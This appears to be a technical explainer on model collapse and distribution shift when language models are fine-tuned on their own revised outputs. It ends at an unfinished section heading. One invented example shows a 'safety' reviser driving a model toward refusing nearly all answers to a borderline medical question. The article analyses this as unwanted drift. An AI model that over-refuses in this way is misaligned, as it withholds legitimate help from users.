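# Training language models on their own revised outputs: distribution shift and model collapse

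## The training loop and what counts as drift or collapse

A large language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of one) that could come next, and writes by drawing tokens one at a time. Developers first train it on a huge body of text, most of it written by people, and then fine-tune it by continuing the training on a far smaller set of examples that show the behaviour they want. Human-written examples are expensive, so developers often have the model write its own. The model drafts an answer and revises it, sometimes after writing a critique, and the developers fine-tune the model on the revision. Constitutional AI, in which a model rewrites its answers to fit a list of principles, works this way. Developers can then repeat the procedure with the fine-tuned model.

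From the second pass on, the model learns from text that its predecessor produced, and errors or habits in that text can carry into the next pass. Model collapse is the progressive loss of the original data distribution under this kind of training. Shumailov and colleagues made it widely known with an experiment published in *Nature* in 2024. The revision loop also revises and selects the text before the model learns from it, often improving it.

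### One round on one prompt

*On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (Qi, Baby and colleagues, 2026) studied several versions of the loop on logic puzzles. Each person in a puzzle is either a knight, who always tells the truth, or a knave, who always lies, and the solver must work out who is which. In an invented example, Ann says that Ben is a knave, and Ben says that he and Ann are both knights.

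Suppose the model's draft makes Ann a knave and Ben a knight. The same model, prompted to act as a critic, objects that if Ben were a knight, his statement would be true and Ann would be a knight too. With the objection in its input, the model rewrites the answer to make Ann a knight and Ben a knave, which is correct, and the critic accepts it. Because the critic rejected the draft and accepted the rewrite, the researchers add the two to the training set as a pair, with the rewrite marked as better. They do this for every puzzle and fine-tune the model on the pairs. The fine-tuned model writes the drafts for the next round.

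The loop uses no answer key, so it depends entirely on the model's ability to judge and repair its own work. In a sample of 100 puzzles, one revision step by Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, turned 27 wrong answers into right ones and 12 right answers into wrong ones. Of the other 61, 47 stayed right and 14 stayed wrong, so accuracy rose from 59 to 74 per cent before any training. A right answer that revision made wrong becomes a training target only if the critic rejects the original and accepts the revision. When the same model was tested as critic on 50 correct and 50 wrong answers, it rejected 24 of the correct ones and accepted 21 of the wrong ones, so this can happen.

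Some notation helps from here on. Write x for the prompt and y for an answer. The policy π(y | x) is the language model seen as a probability distribution over answers to x. The revision step K(y′ | y, x) is the probability that the model rewrites draft y as y′. In round t the revised answers then follow the distribution

q_t(y′ | x) = Σ_y π_t(y | x) K_t(y′ | y, x).

K has the index t because the reviser is usually the same network as the drafter and changes with it. Selection keeps part of q_t, and fine-tuning moves the policy towards that part. Distribution shift means any change in these probabilities, wanted or not.

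### How fine-tuning moves probability

Supervised fine-tuning, the simplest method, trains the model to minimise the average of −log π(y | x) over the selected answers. With enough data and capacity, the model ends up reproducing the distribution of those answers. Wu, Li and Liu (2024), in *Progress or Regress?*, applied this method repeatedly to mathematics, common-sense and programming questions. They sampled 50 answers per question, kept those that agreed with the answer key, trained on them and sampled again.

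In reinforcement learning the model draws answers during training, a reward function r scores them, and each update makes the high-scoring answers more probable. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the usual objective for language models:

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Here π_ref is a frozen copy of the model, normally taken before this stage of training, and β sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from it. The distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(y) log(P(y)/Q(y)).

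Suppose the reference model gives a common answer with probability 0.9 and a rare one with probability 0.1, while the new policy gives them with probabilities 0.99 and 0.01. With natural logarithms, KL(new ‖ reference) is 0.99 log(0.99/0.9) + 0.01 log(0.01/0.1), or about 0.071. KL(reference ‖ new) is about 0.144. If the rare answer vanishes, the first quantity rises only to 0.105, while the second becomes infinite. The training penalty uses the first quantity, so at β = 0.1, eliminating an answer that used to appear one time in ten incurs a penalty of about 0.01 units of reward.

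Rafailov and colleagues say the penalty keeps outputs varied and stops the model from converging on single high-reward answers. How strongly it does this depends on β. In the exact solution of the objective, π(y | x) is proportional to π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β). If two answers are equally probable under π_ref and have rewards of 1 and 0, the worse answer keeps 27 per cent of their combined probability at β = 1, but less than 0.005 per cent at β = 0.1. If each round uses the previous round's model as its reference and the reward stays the same, the exponentials multiply, so T rounds are equivalent to one round with β divided by T.

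Direct preference optimisation (DPO) reaches the same objective without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues solved the formula above for the reward and put the result into the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that a judge prefers one answer to another depends on the difference between their rewards. The unknown normalising constant cancels, and what remains is a loss over pairs of a preferred answer y_w and a rejected answer y_l:

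L = −E[ log σ( β log(π(y_w | x)/π_ref(y_w | x)) − β log(π(y_l | x)/π_ref(y_l | x)) ) ],

where σ is the logistic function. In the puzzle example y_w is the rewrite and y_l the draft, and the critic's verdict stands in for the human judgement that DPO's inventors had in mind.

At the start of training, both ratios equal 1 and the loss is log 2, about 0.693. Suppose β is 0.1 and training doubles the probability of the rewrite while halving that of the draft. The loss falls to 0.626. It would fall by the same amount if the probability of the rewrite halved and that of the draft dropped to an eighth. In the second case, the freed probability goes to answers outside the pair, which nobody selected. This can happen because DPO trains the model on the relative probability of the two answers and doesn't specify how the rest of the distribution should change.

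### Wanted shift, and four things that go by the name of collapse

Distance from human text is not a fault in itself. Rafailov and colleagues give the example of a misconception that half of all people hold. A model should know about the misconception, but it should not assert it in half of its answers. A trainer who teaches the model not to assert it deliberately moves the policy away from the human data.

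In tail loss, rare outputs disappear while common ones stay as good as they were. This is usually the earliest symptom of model collapse. In the two-outcome example, the rare answer's drop from 0.1 to 0.01 is tail loss if that answer was legitimate, and a success if it was an error.

Average quality can also fall, with or without a loss of variety. *A Task-Centric Theory for Iterative Self-Improvement with Easy-to-Hard Curricula* (2026) reports runs on task sets where the starting model's accuracy ranged from 6 to 78 per cent. Over repeated rounds, accuracy declined on tasks that were too easy, and became unstable and could collapse on tasks that were too hard. It improved reliably on tasks of intermediate difficulty.

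Degeneration is a breakdown in the model's output, such as a sentence that repeats without end. Rafailov and colleagues observed it when they removed one factor from the DPO update. That factor shrinks the update for a pair of answers once the model ranks them correctly. Without it, training keeps lowering the probability of the rejected answer, and because a log-probability has no lower limit, this can continue indefinitely.

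A model that learns to revise can also undergo behaviour collapse, in which it settles into one habit, typically returning its draft unchanged. The answers may stay fluent, varied and mostly right, so only comparing the drafts with the revisions reveals the collapse.

Catastrophic forgetting, in which training on a new task overwrites skill at an old one, is neither drift nor collapse. Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, distinguish it from model collapse by its cause, which is interference between tasks rather than the reuse of generated data. A loop that trains only on logic puzzles could cause both at once, and a drop in translation quality would not show which one was responsible.

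Some unwanted drift fits none of these descriptions. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) documents a case in commercial models, in which ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" rose by 175 per cent after the launch of GPT-5.1. The company traced the habit to a reward for a playful "Nerdy" personality, which scored answers with creature words higher in 76.2 per cent of the datasets it audited. That personality produced 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 per cent of its mentions of "goblin". Mentions also grew at nearly the same relative rate in training samples without the Nerdy prompt, and engineers later found many creature words in the supervised fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. OpenAI describes a loop in which rewarded outputs are reused as training examples and strengthen the habit. It does not separate the effect of the reused examples from that of the reward, so the loop's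 share of the rise is unknown. The company adds that the habit never caused an evaluation to fail, as a bug usually would.

### Eight definitions of model collapse

Researchers use the term "model collapse" less consistently than the division above suggests. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, annotated 28 papers by hand and found eight meanings of the term, which they grouped into three families. These concern the average loss on real data (the "population risk"), the shape of the learned distribution, and the benefit of adding more data. They also made a forecast for the case that worries the public most, in which future models are pre-trained on a web that fills up with generated text.

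| What "collapse" means | Family | Forecast by Schaeffer and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss on real data rises catastrophically | Loss | Unlikely |
| Average loss rises at all | Loss | No separate forecast |
| Average loss grows without bound | Loss | Unlikely |
| Variance shrinks towards zero | Shape | Some loss of diversity; total collapse remote |
| Modes (clusters of typical data) vanish or merge | Shape | Expected, extent unclear |
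| The tail of real data disappears | Shape | Expected, extent unclear |
| The model produces data foreign to the real distribution | Shape | No separate forecast |
| Extra data helps less than scaling laws predict | Scaling | Possible, form unknown |

Whether a model has collapsed can depend on the definition used. Alemohammad and colleagues retrained an image generator on synthetic pictures and saw its error double by the fifth round and then level off. They called this collapse because the error had risen, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues concluded from the same curve that the model had avoided collapse because the error had stopped rising. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) notes that the field still has no general definition. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) proposes one for models with a fixed set of parameters, under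 which a model collapses if, in the limit of many rounds and large samples, its parameters end up at least some fixed distance from the true ones with probability 1. This definition describes a single training run, which is useful because nobody can afford more than one with a large model. But a model would also meet the condition if its trainer deliberately moved it away from the human distribution and kept it there. The definition "average loss rises at all" has the same defect.

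Schaeffer and colleagues base their mild forecast on conditions they consider realistic: growing computing power, larger and cleaner datasets, and synthetic data that is added to human data instead of replacing it. They call it highly unrealistic to assume that each model learns only from its predecessor's latest output. That seems right for pre-training, but in the revision loop this assumption is close to normal practice. Wu and colleagues start each later round from the previous model and train it only on that round's samples, and Qi and colleagues also build new pairs for every round. The forecast is therefore little reassurance about such loops, although it is in their favour that they run for only a few rounds and select their training data.

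### What the measures register

Perplexity on human text is the exponential of the average −log probability that the model gives to each token of that text. The average equals the entropy of the human text plus KL(human ‖ model), so perplexity reflects the second of the two directions above, which becomes infinite when an outcome vanishes from the model. Perplexity can still change very little when the model loses part of the tail. If a phrase makes up one outcome in a thousand and the model comes to give it a tenth of that probability, perplexity rises by about 0.14 per cent. Schaeffer and colleagues recommend looking at the loss on rare data separately. Perplexity also rises when a trainer removes a common human error, so an increase doesn't prove that the model has been damaged.

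Entropy, −Σ π(y | x) log π(y | x), measures how widely the policy spreads its probability. In the two-outcome example, it drops from 0.325 to 0.056. But swapping the original probabilities, to 0.1 for the common answer and 0.9 for the rare one, leaves entropy unchanged even though the KL divergence between the two policies is 1.76. High entropy also doesn't guarantee good output, since a policy that produces random gibberish has very high entropy.

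Counting word sequences takes less computation. An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words or tokens, and the distinct n-gram score divides the number of different n-grams in a sample by the total number. Xie and Hu list falling entropy, fewer distinct n-grams and a rising probability of the most frequent tokens as warning signs of collapse. However, the distinct n-gram score compares wording rather than meaning, so it counts paraphrases as different. In *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (Geng, Mohamed and colleagues, 2026), a Llama model that repeatedly rephrased one sentence alternated between "The story commences with a prologue" and "The narrative begins with a prologue", which mean nearly the same thing. The score also depends on sample size, since longer samples repeat more n-grams. The repeated n-gram rate, the share of n-grams in one answer that have already occurred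 in it, detects endless loops but not a model that gives the same fluent answer to the same question a thousand times.

For questions with a checkable answer, researchers compare pass@1, the accuracy of a single attempt, with pass@k, the share of questions for which at least one of k attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, pass@k for that question is 1 − (1 − p)^k. For example, a model that solves one question with probability 0.6 and another with probability 0.05 has an average pass@1 of 32.5 per cent and an average pass@32 of about 90 per cent. If training raises the first probability to 0.95 and cuts the second to 0.001, pass@1 rises to almost 48 per cent, but pass@32 falls to about 52 per cent. A leaderboard that reports only pass@1 would show a large improvement, even though the model can now rarely solve the second question.

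A benchmark score can rise while outputs narrow because selection followed by fine-tuning shifts probability towards answers that already succeed fairly often. Every such shift raises pass@1, while losing an answer that succeeded one time in twenty barely lowers it. Wu and colleagues scored their models with greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token, so less probable alternatives did not affect the score. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, alternating supervised fine-tuning and DPO raised Mistral-7B's score from 61.8 to 72.8 per cent. Across their experiments, the diversity of solutions and the performance on unfamiliar kinds of problem declined as pass@1 rose, which they call "self-improvement reversal". They selected answers with an answer key, so a filter that misjudges final answers cannot explain the decline.

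The extent of the narrowing varies. *Mind the Gap* (2024) measured diversity by pass@k and reports that it declined over the rounds for Qwen 1.5 7B, while the gains from self-improvement ran out within four rounds. Qi and colleagues found no such decline. Three rounds of the variant that selects among drafts without revising them raised Gemma 3 4B from 31.0 to 44.1 per cent at pass@1, while pass@32 barely changed, at 78.8 per cent against 78.0. They interpret this as sharpening, meaning that the model more reliably finds solutions it could already find in 32 tries. But each of their puzzles has only one correct solution, so a model could lose every line of reasoning except one that reaches it and still keep its score.

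## What repeated revision does to text before any training

Some of the drift in a training loop comes from the revision step alone. Researchers can study this drift separately by keeping the model's weights fixed while it repeatedly rewrites its own output.

### A perfectly fitted model still moves

For a single prompt, let p be the model's distribution over answers and K the revision step, as before. If the developers keep every revision, the training data follow the distribution of revised answers, pK (written q_t earlier). With unlimited data and enough capacity, supervised fine-tuning reproduces pK exactly, so the model moves from p to pK even without training errors. A finite sample adds errors to this shift.

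If the same reviser then revises the new model's drafts, the next round gives pK², and T rounds give pKᵀ. Revising the original model's drafts T times without training produces exactly the same distribution, so experiments with fixed weights are relevant to the training loop. The equality fails once the reviser changes.

In an invented example, a model answers a borderline medical question directly 60 per cent of the time, hedges 30 per cent of the time and refuses 10 per cent of the time. A reviser prompted to make answers safer leaves 20 per cent of direct answers unchanged, hedges 60 per cent and turns 20 per cent into refusals. It also turns 20 per cent of hedged answers into refusals and leaves the rest hedged. It never changes a refusal. The reviser does not change between rounds.

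| Round | Direct | Hedged | Refusal | Entropy (nats) | KL(start ‖ current) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.600 | 0.300 | 0.100 | 0.90 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.120 | 0.600 | 0.280 | 0.92 | 0.65 |
| 2 | 0.024 | 0.552 | 0.424 | 0.78 | 1.60 |
| 5 | 0.000 | 0.295 | 0.705 | 0.61 | 4.64 |
| 10 | 0.000 | 0.097 | 0.903 | 0.32 | 9.78 |

The first round of revision raises entropy slightly, although it removes four fifths of the direct answers and increases the KL divergence from 0 to 0.65. The trainer might have wanted this result, since hedged answers double to 60 per cent, but later rounds with the same reviser gradually reduce their share.

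Over repeated rounds, the model's refusal rate approaches 100 per cent, because each round turns a fifth of the remaining answers into refusals and no refusals back into answers. If the reviser rewrote 5 per cent of refusals as hedged answers, the limit would be 80 per cent refusals and 20 per cent hedged answers, whatever the starting probabilities. Adding human answers to each round's data would also keep the refusal rate below 100 per cent.

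Geng and colleagues describe two general properties of such chains. First, a revision step cannot lower entropy if, for each answer, the probabilities of revising to it sum to 1 over all possible drafts. In the example, these sums are 0.2 for direct answers and 1.4 for each of the other two, so this guarantee does not apply. Second, the KL divergence between two distributions cannot grow when the same K acts on both. If a second model starts at 0.1 direct, 0.3 hedged and 0.6 refusal, the first model's divergence from it falls from 0.90 to 0.38 after one revision step. Revision therefore tends to erase differences between the starting models, including whatever one of them had learned from better human data. Some differences can survive, because a chain can have several separate end states or cycle among answers without settling.

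### Right and wrong answers

On questions with a checkable answer, K shrinks to two numbers. Let a be the chance that revision spoils a right answer and b the chance that it repairs a wrong one. If both stay constant, accuracy after t revisions is

A_t = L + (1 − a − b)^t (A_0 − L), with L = b/(a + b).

The starting accuracy A_0 drops out as t grows, so the limit L depends only on the reviser.

The Gemma 3 4B results on knights-and-knaves puzzles show how quickly this can happen. There, a = 12/59 = 0.20 and b = 27/41 = 0.66, so the limit is about 76 per cent. The first revision raised accuracy to 74 per cent, so at those rates all later revisions together would add only about two points. A model that started at 90 per cent and revised at the same rates would fall to 78 per cent after one revision.

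Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, tested the formula on eight models and eight datasets. They estimated both rates from a single round, and their predictions for later rounds closely matched five rounds of actual revision. With Llama 3 8B, they also set the starting accuracy artificially at six levels from 0 to 100 per cent, and accuracy converged to the same value each time. The two rates stayed nearly constant across rounds for that model. The models are old, and the prompt only repeated the question, so the rates may not stay constant for a reviser that writes a long critique first.

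*MarkovScale* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same formula to decide whether to revise. It estimates the model's chance of answering a question correctly on the first attempt, and skips revision if that chance exceeds L plus a margin for error. A training loop that revises every draft lacks this safeguard, and can train the model towards worse answers on questions the model already answers well.

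### Abstracts that nearly stop changing

Free text has too many possible versions to write K down, so researchers follow individual texts instead. In *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?*, Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5 revise 50 abstracts from the machine-learning conference ICML 2025 ten times each. They measured the change at each step by edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one version into the next, divided by the length of the longer version.

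At temperature 0 (effectively greedy decoding), the first revision changed 5.9 per cent of the text on average and the tenth changed 0.03 per cent. At the default temperature, which leaves some randomness in the choice of tokens, the tenth revision still changed 0.55 per cent. An abstract counted as settled once two consecutive revisions each changed less than 2 per cent of the text and less than 3 per cent of the word count. All 50 abstracts settled at both temperatures, after an average of 2.4 revisions at the default temperature and 1.4 at temperature 0. Fifteen abstracts from ICML 2020, written before such models were in common use, behaved similarly.

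At the default temperature, the average edit shrank towards a floor of 0.7 per cent, with each round removing about 60 per cent of the remaining distance. An abstract that had stopped changing could start changing again. At temperature 0, the model returned each of the 50 abstracts unchanged in at least one step, but 8 per cent of them changed in the last step.

Wu, Xu and colleagues describe this as relaxation towards a region of text that the model prefers. Their data support the relaxation better than the shared region, because they compared each abstract with its own earlier versions and did not measure whether the 50 abstracts became more like one another. Each abstract may settle close to its own starting point, in which case revision would polish the whole set without making it less varied. The quality ratings are also inconclusive. Gemini 3.5 Flash, acting as judge on ten of the abstracts,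 chose the final version every time and scored its scientific style at a perfect 5.0 on average, up from 3.5, but the two language models could share a bias towards the same style.

*When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (2024) comes closer to the missing comparison. In its experiments, language models passed a text along a chain, each rewriting the previous model's version, while the researchers tracked toxicity, positivity, reading difficulty and length. According to *Mutation Without Variation* (2026), they estimated how strongly the chain pulled each property toward a common value by regressing the property's final value on its initial one. A flat regression line means that the final value doesn't depend on the initial one. The pull was stronger for toxicity than for length, so texts can evidently converge in one respect while remaining different in others. Its strength also varied with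 the starting text, the instructions and the model.

### Sentences that keep changing

Geng and colleagues had four models rephrase 150 opening sentences from each of three collections (book summaries, film scripts and news) 50 times in succession. With greedy decoding, most chains soon reached a fixed sentence or a short cycle, which seems at first to contradict the abstracts. *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models* (2025) also found that successive paraphrasing settles into stable cycles, and *Mutation Without Variation* cites a similar alternation between a few variants when models repeatedly refactor code.

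Sampling at temperature 0.7 changed the results. GPT-4o-mini produced an average of 24 to 31 distinct sentences per chain over 50 steps, depending on the collection. When the chains ran for 500 steps, the averages rose to between 104 and 163. In the last 50 of those steps, 66 to 76 per cent of chains still produced at least one sentence new to the chain, while only 5 to 11 per cent had narrowed to three sentences or fewer.

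Repeated revision can produce new wording without preserving variety, though. In one sampled chain, Llama 3.1 8B started from "We begin with a prologue." By round 50, the sentence had grown from five words to 36, with added claims that the prologue offers background information, establishes the setting and lets later events unfold coherently, despite an instruction to preserve all the original meaning. At the same temperature, Qwen2.5 7B only changed "begin" to "start" and back again.

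The count of distinct sentences also follows one chain of revisions over time, whereas a training set contains the outputs of many chains at a single round. If many chains produced the same stock phrases, each could still have a high count while the training set grew uniform.

Running the chains for 500 steps is also not enough to show where they end up. Geng and colleagues estimated the transition probabilities among the sentences that recurred in each chain, usually about ten, and grouped the rest together. The long-run distribution they calculated from the first half of a chain predicted the second half worse than the first half's raw frequencies did, so the chains had not settled. This matters less for training, because developers rarely run more than a few rounds and what the model learns depends on the early steps.

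### Clinical notes that lose their details

Edit distance and sentence counts don't measure whether a text keeps its information. Liu, Soni and Nguyen (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of the Quality of Synthetic Clinical Notes Rephrased by LLMs*, tested this with hospital notes from MIMIC, a set of de-identified patient records. Open models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, all with 7 or 8 billion parameters, rephrased the notes. To study repetition, the researchers ran five rounds of rephrasing, each starting from the previous round's output. After every round, they trained and tested new classifiers on rephrased notes.

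The classifier's performance at predicting whether a patient would return to hospital within 30 days stayed stable over the five rounds. Its performance on diagnosis coding, in which it must pick all the codes that apply to a patient from a list of nearly 8,000, declined from round to round. The total decline was sometimes large, but it was gradual, and the researchers saw no sudden collapse.

The stable result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the classifier was only slightly better than guessing even with human-written notes, so its score had little room to fall. The score is the probability that the classifier ranks a patient who returned above one who did not, and guessing gives 0.5. With human-written notes, the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 0.57 to 0.69. After one rephrasing of whole notes, the three models' averages were between 0.56 and 0.64. The F1 score for coding,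 which penalises both missed and wrong codes, had much more room to fall. It was 0.564 with human-written notes and between 0.452 and 0.522 after the same rephrasing.

Omission explains much of that first drop. In an automated check of 25 notes, the original supported 90 per cent of the claims in Llama's versions, but those versions kept only 59 per cent of the original's facts. For five notes of more than 2,000 words, the share kept was 31 per cent. Rephrasing these long notes in pieces of about 150 words raised that share to 79 per cent but also produced more unsupported claims. A fact that one version omits is unlikely to return, because the next rephrasing uses only that version. Omission thus has the same role as refusal in the three-answer example.

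Stronger models may damage text more by altering content than by deleting it. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026) examined repeated document editing and attributed 70 to 73 per cent of the damage by GPT-4o and GPT-5 Nano to deletion. For Claude 4.6 Opus and Sonnet, deletion accounted for only 22 to 27 per cent, and most of the damage was altered content. Checking that the revised text is as long as the original would miss most of the damage by the Claude models.

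### Why the results differ

The studies used different prompts. Wu, Xu and colleagues told GPT-5.5 to avoid needless synonyms and added, "If a sentence is already optimal, keep it unchanged." When a text stops changing under that prompt, it is partly because the model is following instructions. Geng and colleagues told their models to rephrase, and Liu and colleagues requested a "diverse paraphrase", so returning the same text would have violated both prompts. Geng and colleagues also tried a shorter rephrasing prompt on GPT-4o-mini, which changed the results much less than switching between greedy decoding and sampling did. But both versions called for a rephrasing, so the comparison does not show the effect of allowing the model to leave text unchanged. Changing the task can matter far more. *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops* (2026) notes in its review of earlier work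 that repeated paraphrasing may make meanings converge, while repeated negation may make them diverge.

Much of the difference between abstracts that settle under repeated revision and sentences that don't comes from the decoding method. At temperature 0, the revisions are likely to reach a repeated text or a short cycle, because the same input nearly always gives the same output. With sampling, the wording keeps changing among near-equivalents even when the meaning has stopped changing.

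All three studies also gave the model a complete text to revise. Liu and colleagues give this as one reason their models did not drift into irrelevant content. After the first round, however, that text was the previous version instead of the human original. The GPT-5.5 prompt repeated the paper's title at every step, but the title could not restore lost details. Showing the model the original note each time would be an obvious remedy for the decline in coding, but none of the three studies tried it.

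K also differs between language models, so results from one reviser are a poor basis for predicting another's. In *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave 19 models up to eight revisions to meet requirements such as an exact word count. After each attempt, a program listed every remaining violation. Average success rates ranged from 17.4 per cent for Qwen3 1.7B to 99.8 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. On word-count tasks with identical first drafts, Llama 3.1 8B succeeded 76.2 per cent of the time and the larger Qwen3 14B 17.1 per cent. Failed runs often returned to an earlier draft word for word.

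The three main studies' findings are compatible because each study measured something different. For example, a clinical note could nearly stop changing after three rounds of revision, keep switching between a few synonyms, and still lack a diagnosis that was dropped in the first round.

### What changes once the weights do

None of these experiments retrained the model that did the revising. Geng and colleagues distinguish their chains from model collapse for this reason, and Liu and colleagues stress that they retrained only the classifiers. Such experiments can show what the first round of revised training data would look like. Using them to predict later rounds requires assuming that K stays fixed, but in most loops the drafter and the reviser are the same network, so training changes both.

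In the three-answer example, training on the first round's refusals could also make the reviser stricter. If it then turns 40 per cent of the remaining answers into refusals instead of 20, refusals reach 57 per cent in round 2, compared with 42 per cent for a fixed reviser. If training instead teaches the model to leave drafts unchanged, refusals stay at 28 per cent. The first round's data are identical in both cases, so an experiment with fixed weights cannot show which one training would produce.

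Training also spreads changes across prompts. Revising an abstract with fixed weights doesn't change the model's answers to other prompts, but fine-tuning on a thousand revised abstracts alters weights that the model also uses to write emails and answer medical questions, so some of the new style may appear there. We can't observe this effect in a chain of revisions without training, because each text is revised separately.

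The reviser can copy details from the text in front of it, but after fine-tuning the model has to draft from the prompt alone. A rare drug name may survive five rounds of rephrasing because the reviser copies it each time. A model trained on the result may still fail to produce that name when it isn't in the prompt, depending on how well training preserves rare outputs.

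## Why refitting a model to its own samples loses rare outputs

A model that learns only from its own samples gradually loses its rarest outputs, even if the reviser returns every draft unchanged and nobody selects among the drafts. A perfectly fitted model would not change in this case, but real rounds use a finite sample, a network of fixed size and an imperfect training procedure.

### Three sources of error

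*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) attributes the loss to three errors that build up over the rounds, mainly statistical approximation error, which comes from finite samples. An answer with a probability of one in ten thousand has a 90 per cent chance of being absent from a thousand samples. If it is absent, a model fitted to those samples has no evidence that the answer exists. This sampling error disappears as the number of samples goes to infinity.

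Functional expressivity error comes from a model's limited capacity. A single bell curve fitted to data with two separate peaks puts much of its probability in the gap between them, however many samples it gets. Without the other errors, this error occurs only in the first round, because every later model is fitted to data from a single bell curve, which it can represent exactly.

Functional approximation error comes from the training procedure, for example from the biases of gradient descent or the choice of objective. It would remain even with infinite data and a network of any size. The errors also interact, because a more flexible network can fit both the true distribution and the sampling noise more closely, and the next model is then trained on that noise.

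### The Gaussian case

The effect of finite samples is easiest to calculate when each output is a single number from a normal (Gaussian) distribution with variance σ². Each round draws M numbers from the current distribution and replaces it with a new normal distribution fitted to them. Because the numbers do come from a normal distribution and the fit is computed exactly, the only error comes from using a finite sample.

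The maximum-likelihood estimate of the variance is the average squared distance of the samples from their own mean. Measured from the true mean, that average would be σ² in expectation. But the sample mean sits slightly closer to the samples than the true mean does, and this lowers the expected result by σ²/M:

E[new variance] = σ² − σ²/M = (1 − 1/M) σ².

With 100 samples a round, each round multiplies the variance by 0.99 on average, so about 37 per cent of it (0.99¹⁰⁰) is left after 100 rounds.

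Dividing by M − 1 instead of M removes this bias, and the expected variance then stays at its starting value forever. Yet Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, prove that the variance still tends to zero with probability 1. Each round multiplies it by a random factor:

σ²_{t+1} = σ²_t · χ²_{M−1}/(M − 1),

where χ²_{M−1} is the sum of M − 1 squared draws from a standard normal distribution. The factor averages exactly 1, but a long product of such factors usually ends up far below 1. Take a simpler factor that is 1.5 or 0.5 with equal probability. After two rounds the product is 2.25, 0.75, 0.75 or 0.25. These four values average 1, but three of them are below 1, because a rise of half followed by a fall of half leaves a loss.

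Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. For M = 100, the logarithm of the factor averages about −0.0101, so over many rounds the sum tends to minus infinity and the variance to zero. After 100 rounds, the median run keeps about 36 per cent of its variance, although roughly a quarter of runs have more than they started with. After 1,000 rounds, the median run keeps 0.004 per cent, and about one run in a hundred is still above its starting value. Those few runs have variances large enough to keep the average at its original level. With the maximum-likelihood estimate, bias shrinks the variance further, so the median run keeps only about 13 per cent after 100 rounds.

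The mean also drifts. With 100 samples, each round shifts it by about a tenth of the current standard deviation, and nothing corrects the error. The drift stops once the variance is close to zero, so a run ends with a narrow spike, usually centered away from the original mean.

This takes many rounds. Suresh and colleagues show that, with M samples per round, the probability that the standard deviation still exceeds ε after t rounds is at most (σ_0/ε) exp(−t/(4M − 1)), where σ_0 is its starting value. For M = 100, this bound gives at least a 95 per cent probability that the standard deviation has fallen to a tenth of σ_0 after about 2,100 rounds. A direct calculation using the logarithm of the standard deviation gives about 1,300. The number of rounds needed grows in proportion to M, so three or four rounds with thousands of samples would barely change the overall spread.

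### Words as gene variants

Rare words and answers disappear much sooner than the overall spread of outputs does. Riis (2026), in *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems*, treats a body of text as a population of words, and each round samples the next generation from it. If a word makes up a share μ of the text and the model ignores word order, the word's count in a new batch of M words follows a binomial distribution with M trials and success probability μ. This is exactly the Wright–Fisher process, which population geneticists use to describe how a gene variant that neither helps nor harms its carriers becomes more or less common by chance.

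Refitting a model to its own samples does not change a word's expected share of the text, but a word with share μ is missing from a batch of M words with probability (1 − μ)^M. For a word that occurs once in 100,000 and a batch of 100,000 words, this is about 37 per cent. A model that gives unseen words zero probability can never produce the missing word again. If the refitting is repeated, chance eventually leaves only one word. Because expected shares stay constant, a word that starts with k of the M places has probability k/M of being the one that remains.

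Suresh and colleagues calculated that a word occurring λ times in the original text survives t rounds of refitting with a probability of about 1 − exp(−λ g_t), where g_1 = 1 and g_{t+1} = 1 − exp(−g_t). After 12 rounds, a word that occurred once has a 14 per cent chance of survival. A word that occurred ten times has a 77 per cent chance, and one that occurred a hundred times is almost certain to survive.

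The chance of losing a rare output therefore depends more on how many times it appears in the dataset than on the dataset's size. If a fine-tuning set of ten thousand medical answers contained a particular rare diagnosis only twice, the other 9,998 answers would not reduce the chance of losing it.

Riis ran the loop on the fiction of Arthur Conan Doyle and on texts by Jane Austen and Charles Darwin, using a trigram model, which chooses each word from the words that have followed the previous two. When every round replaced the whole text, 41 to 47 per cent of the distinct words survived 12 rounds, but only 17 to 21 per cent of the distinct three-word sequences did. A sequence can disappear even if all three of its words remain. The model then uses a shorter context, and its text stays fluent but becomes more generic.

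Losing rare forms can also be useful. In a small trial, Riis added misspelled variants to Austen's text, and the loop removed many of them along with some of Austen's own rare words.

If each round regenerates only a fraction α of the text and keeps the rest, α changes how fast words disappear but not each word's eventual chance of surviving. The paper's main text and appendix define "keep" differently. In the main text, the retained part preserves each word's share exactly, and the variance of the new share is α²μ(1 − μ)/M. In the appendix, the retained part is a random sample that can itself lose words, and the variance is about α(2 − α)μ(1 − μ)/M. At α = 0.25, the appendix's variance is seven times the main text's.

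The literary experiment fits the appendix's theory poorly. At α = 0.5, 81 to 84 per cent of distinct words survived, about twice the share under full replacement (α = 1). The theory predicts a far smaller gap for a word that occurs once, with a 17 per cent chance of surviving 12 rounds at α = 0.5 and 14 per cent at α = 1. The program may have kept the same stretch of the original text in every round, which would have protected that stretch's vocabulary permanently. Keeping human text this way has a much stronger effect than slowing replacement, as the next section explains.

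Riis does not claim that large language models behave like trigram models. A neural network gives every token some probability and can often produce a phrase it has not seen, so a lost word can return. It also starts from pre-trained weights, which hold far more information than one round of samples.

### What selection adds

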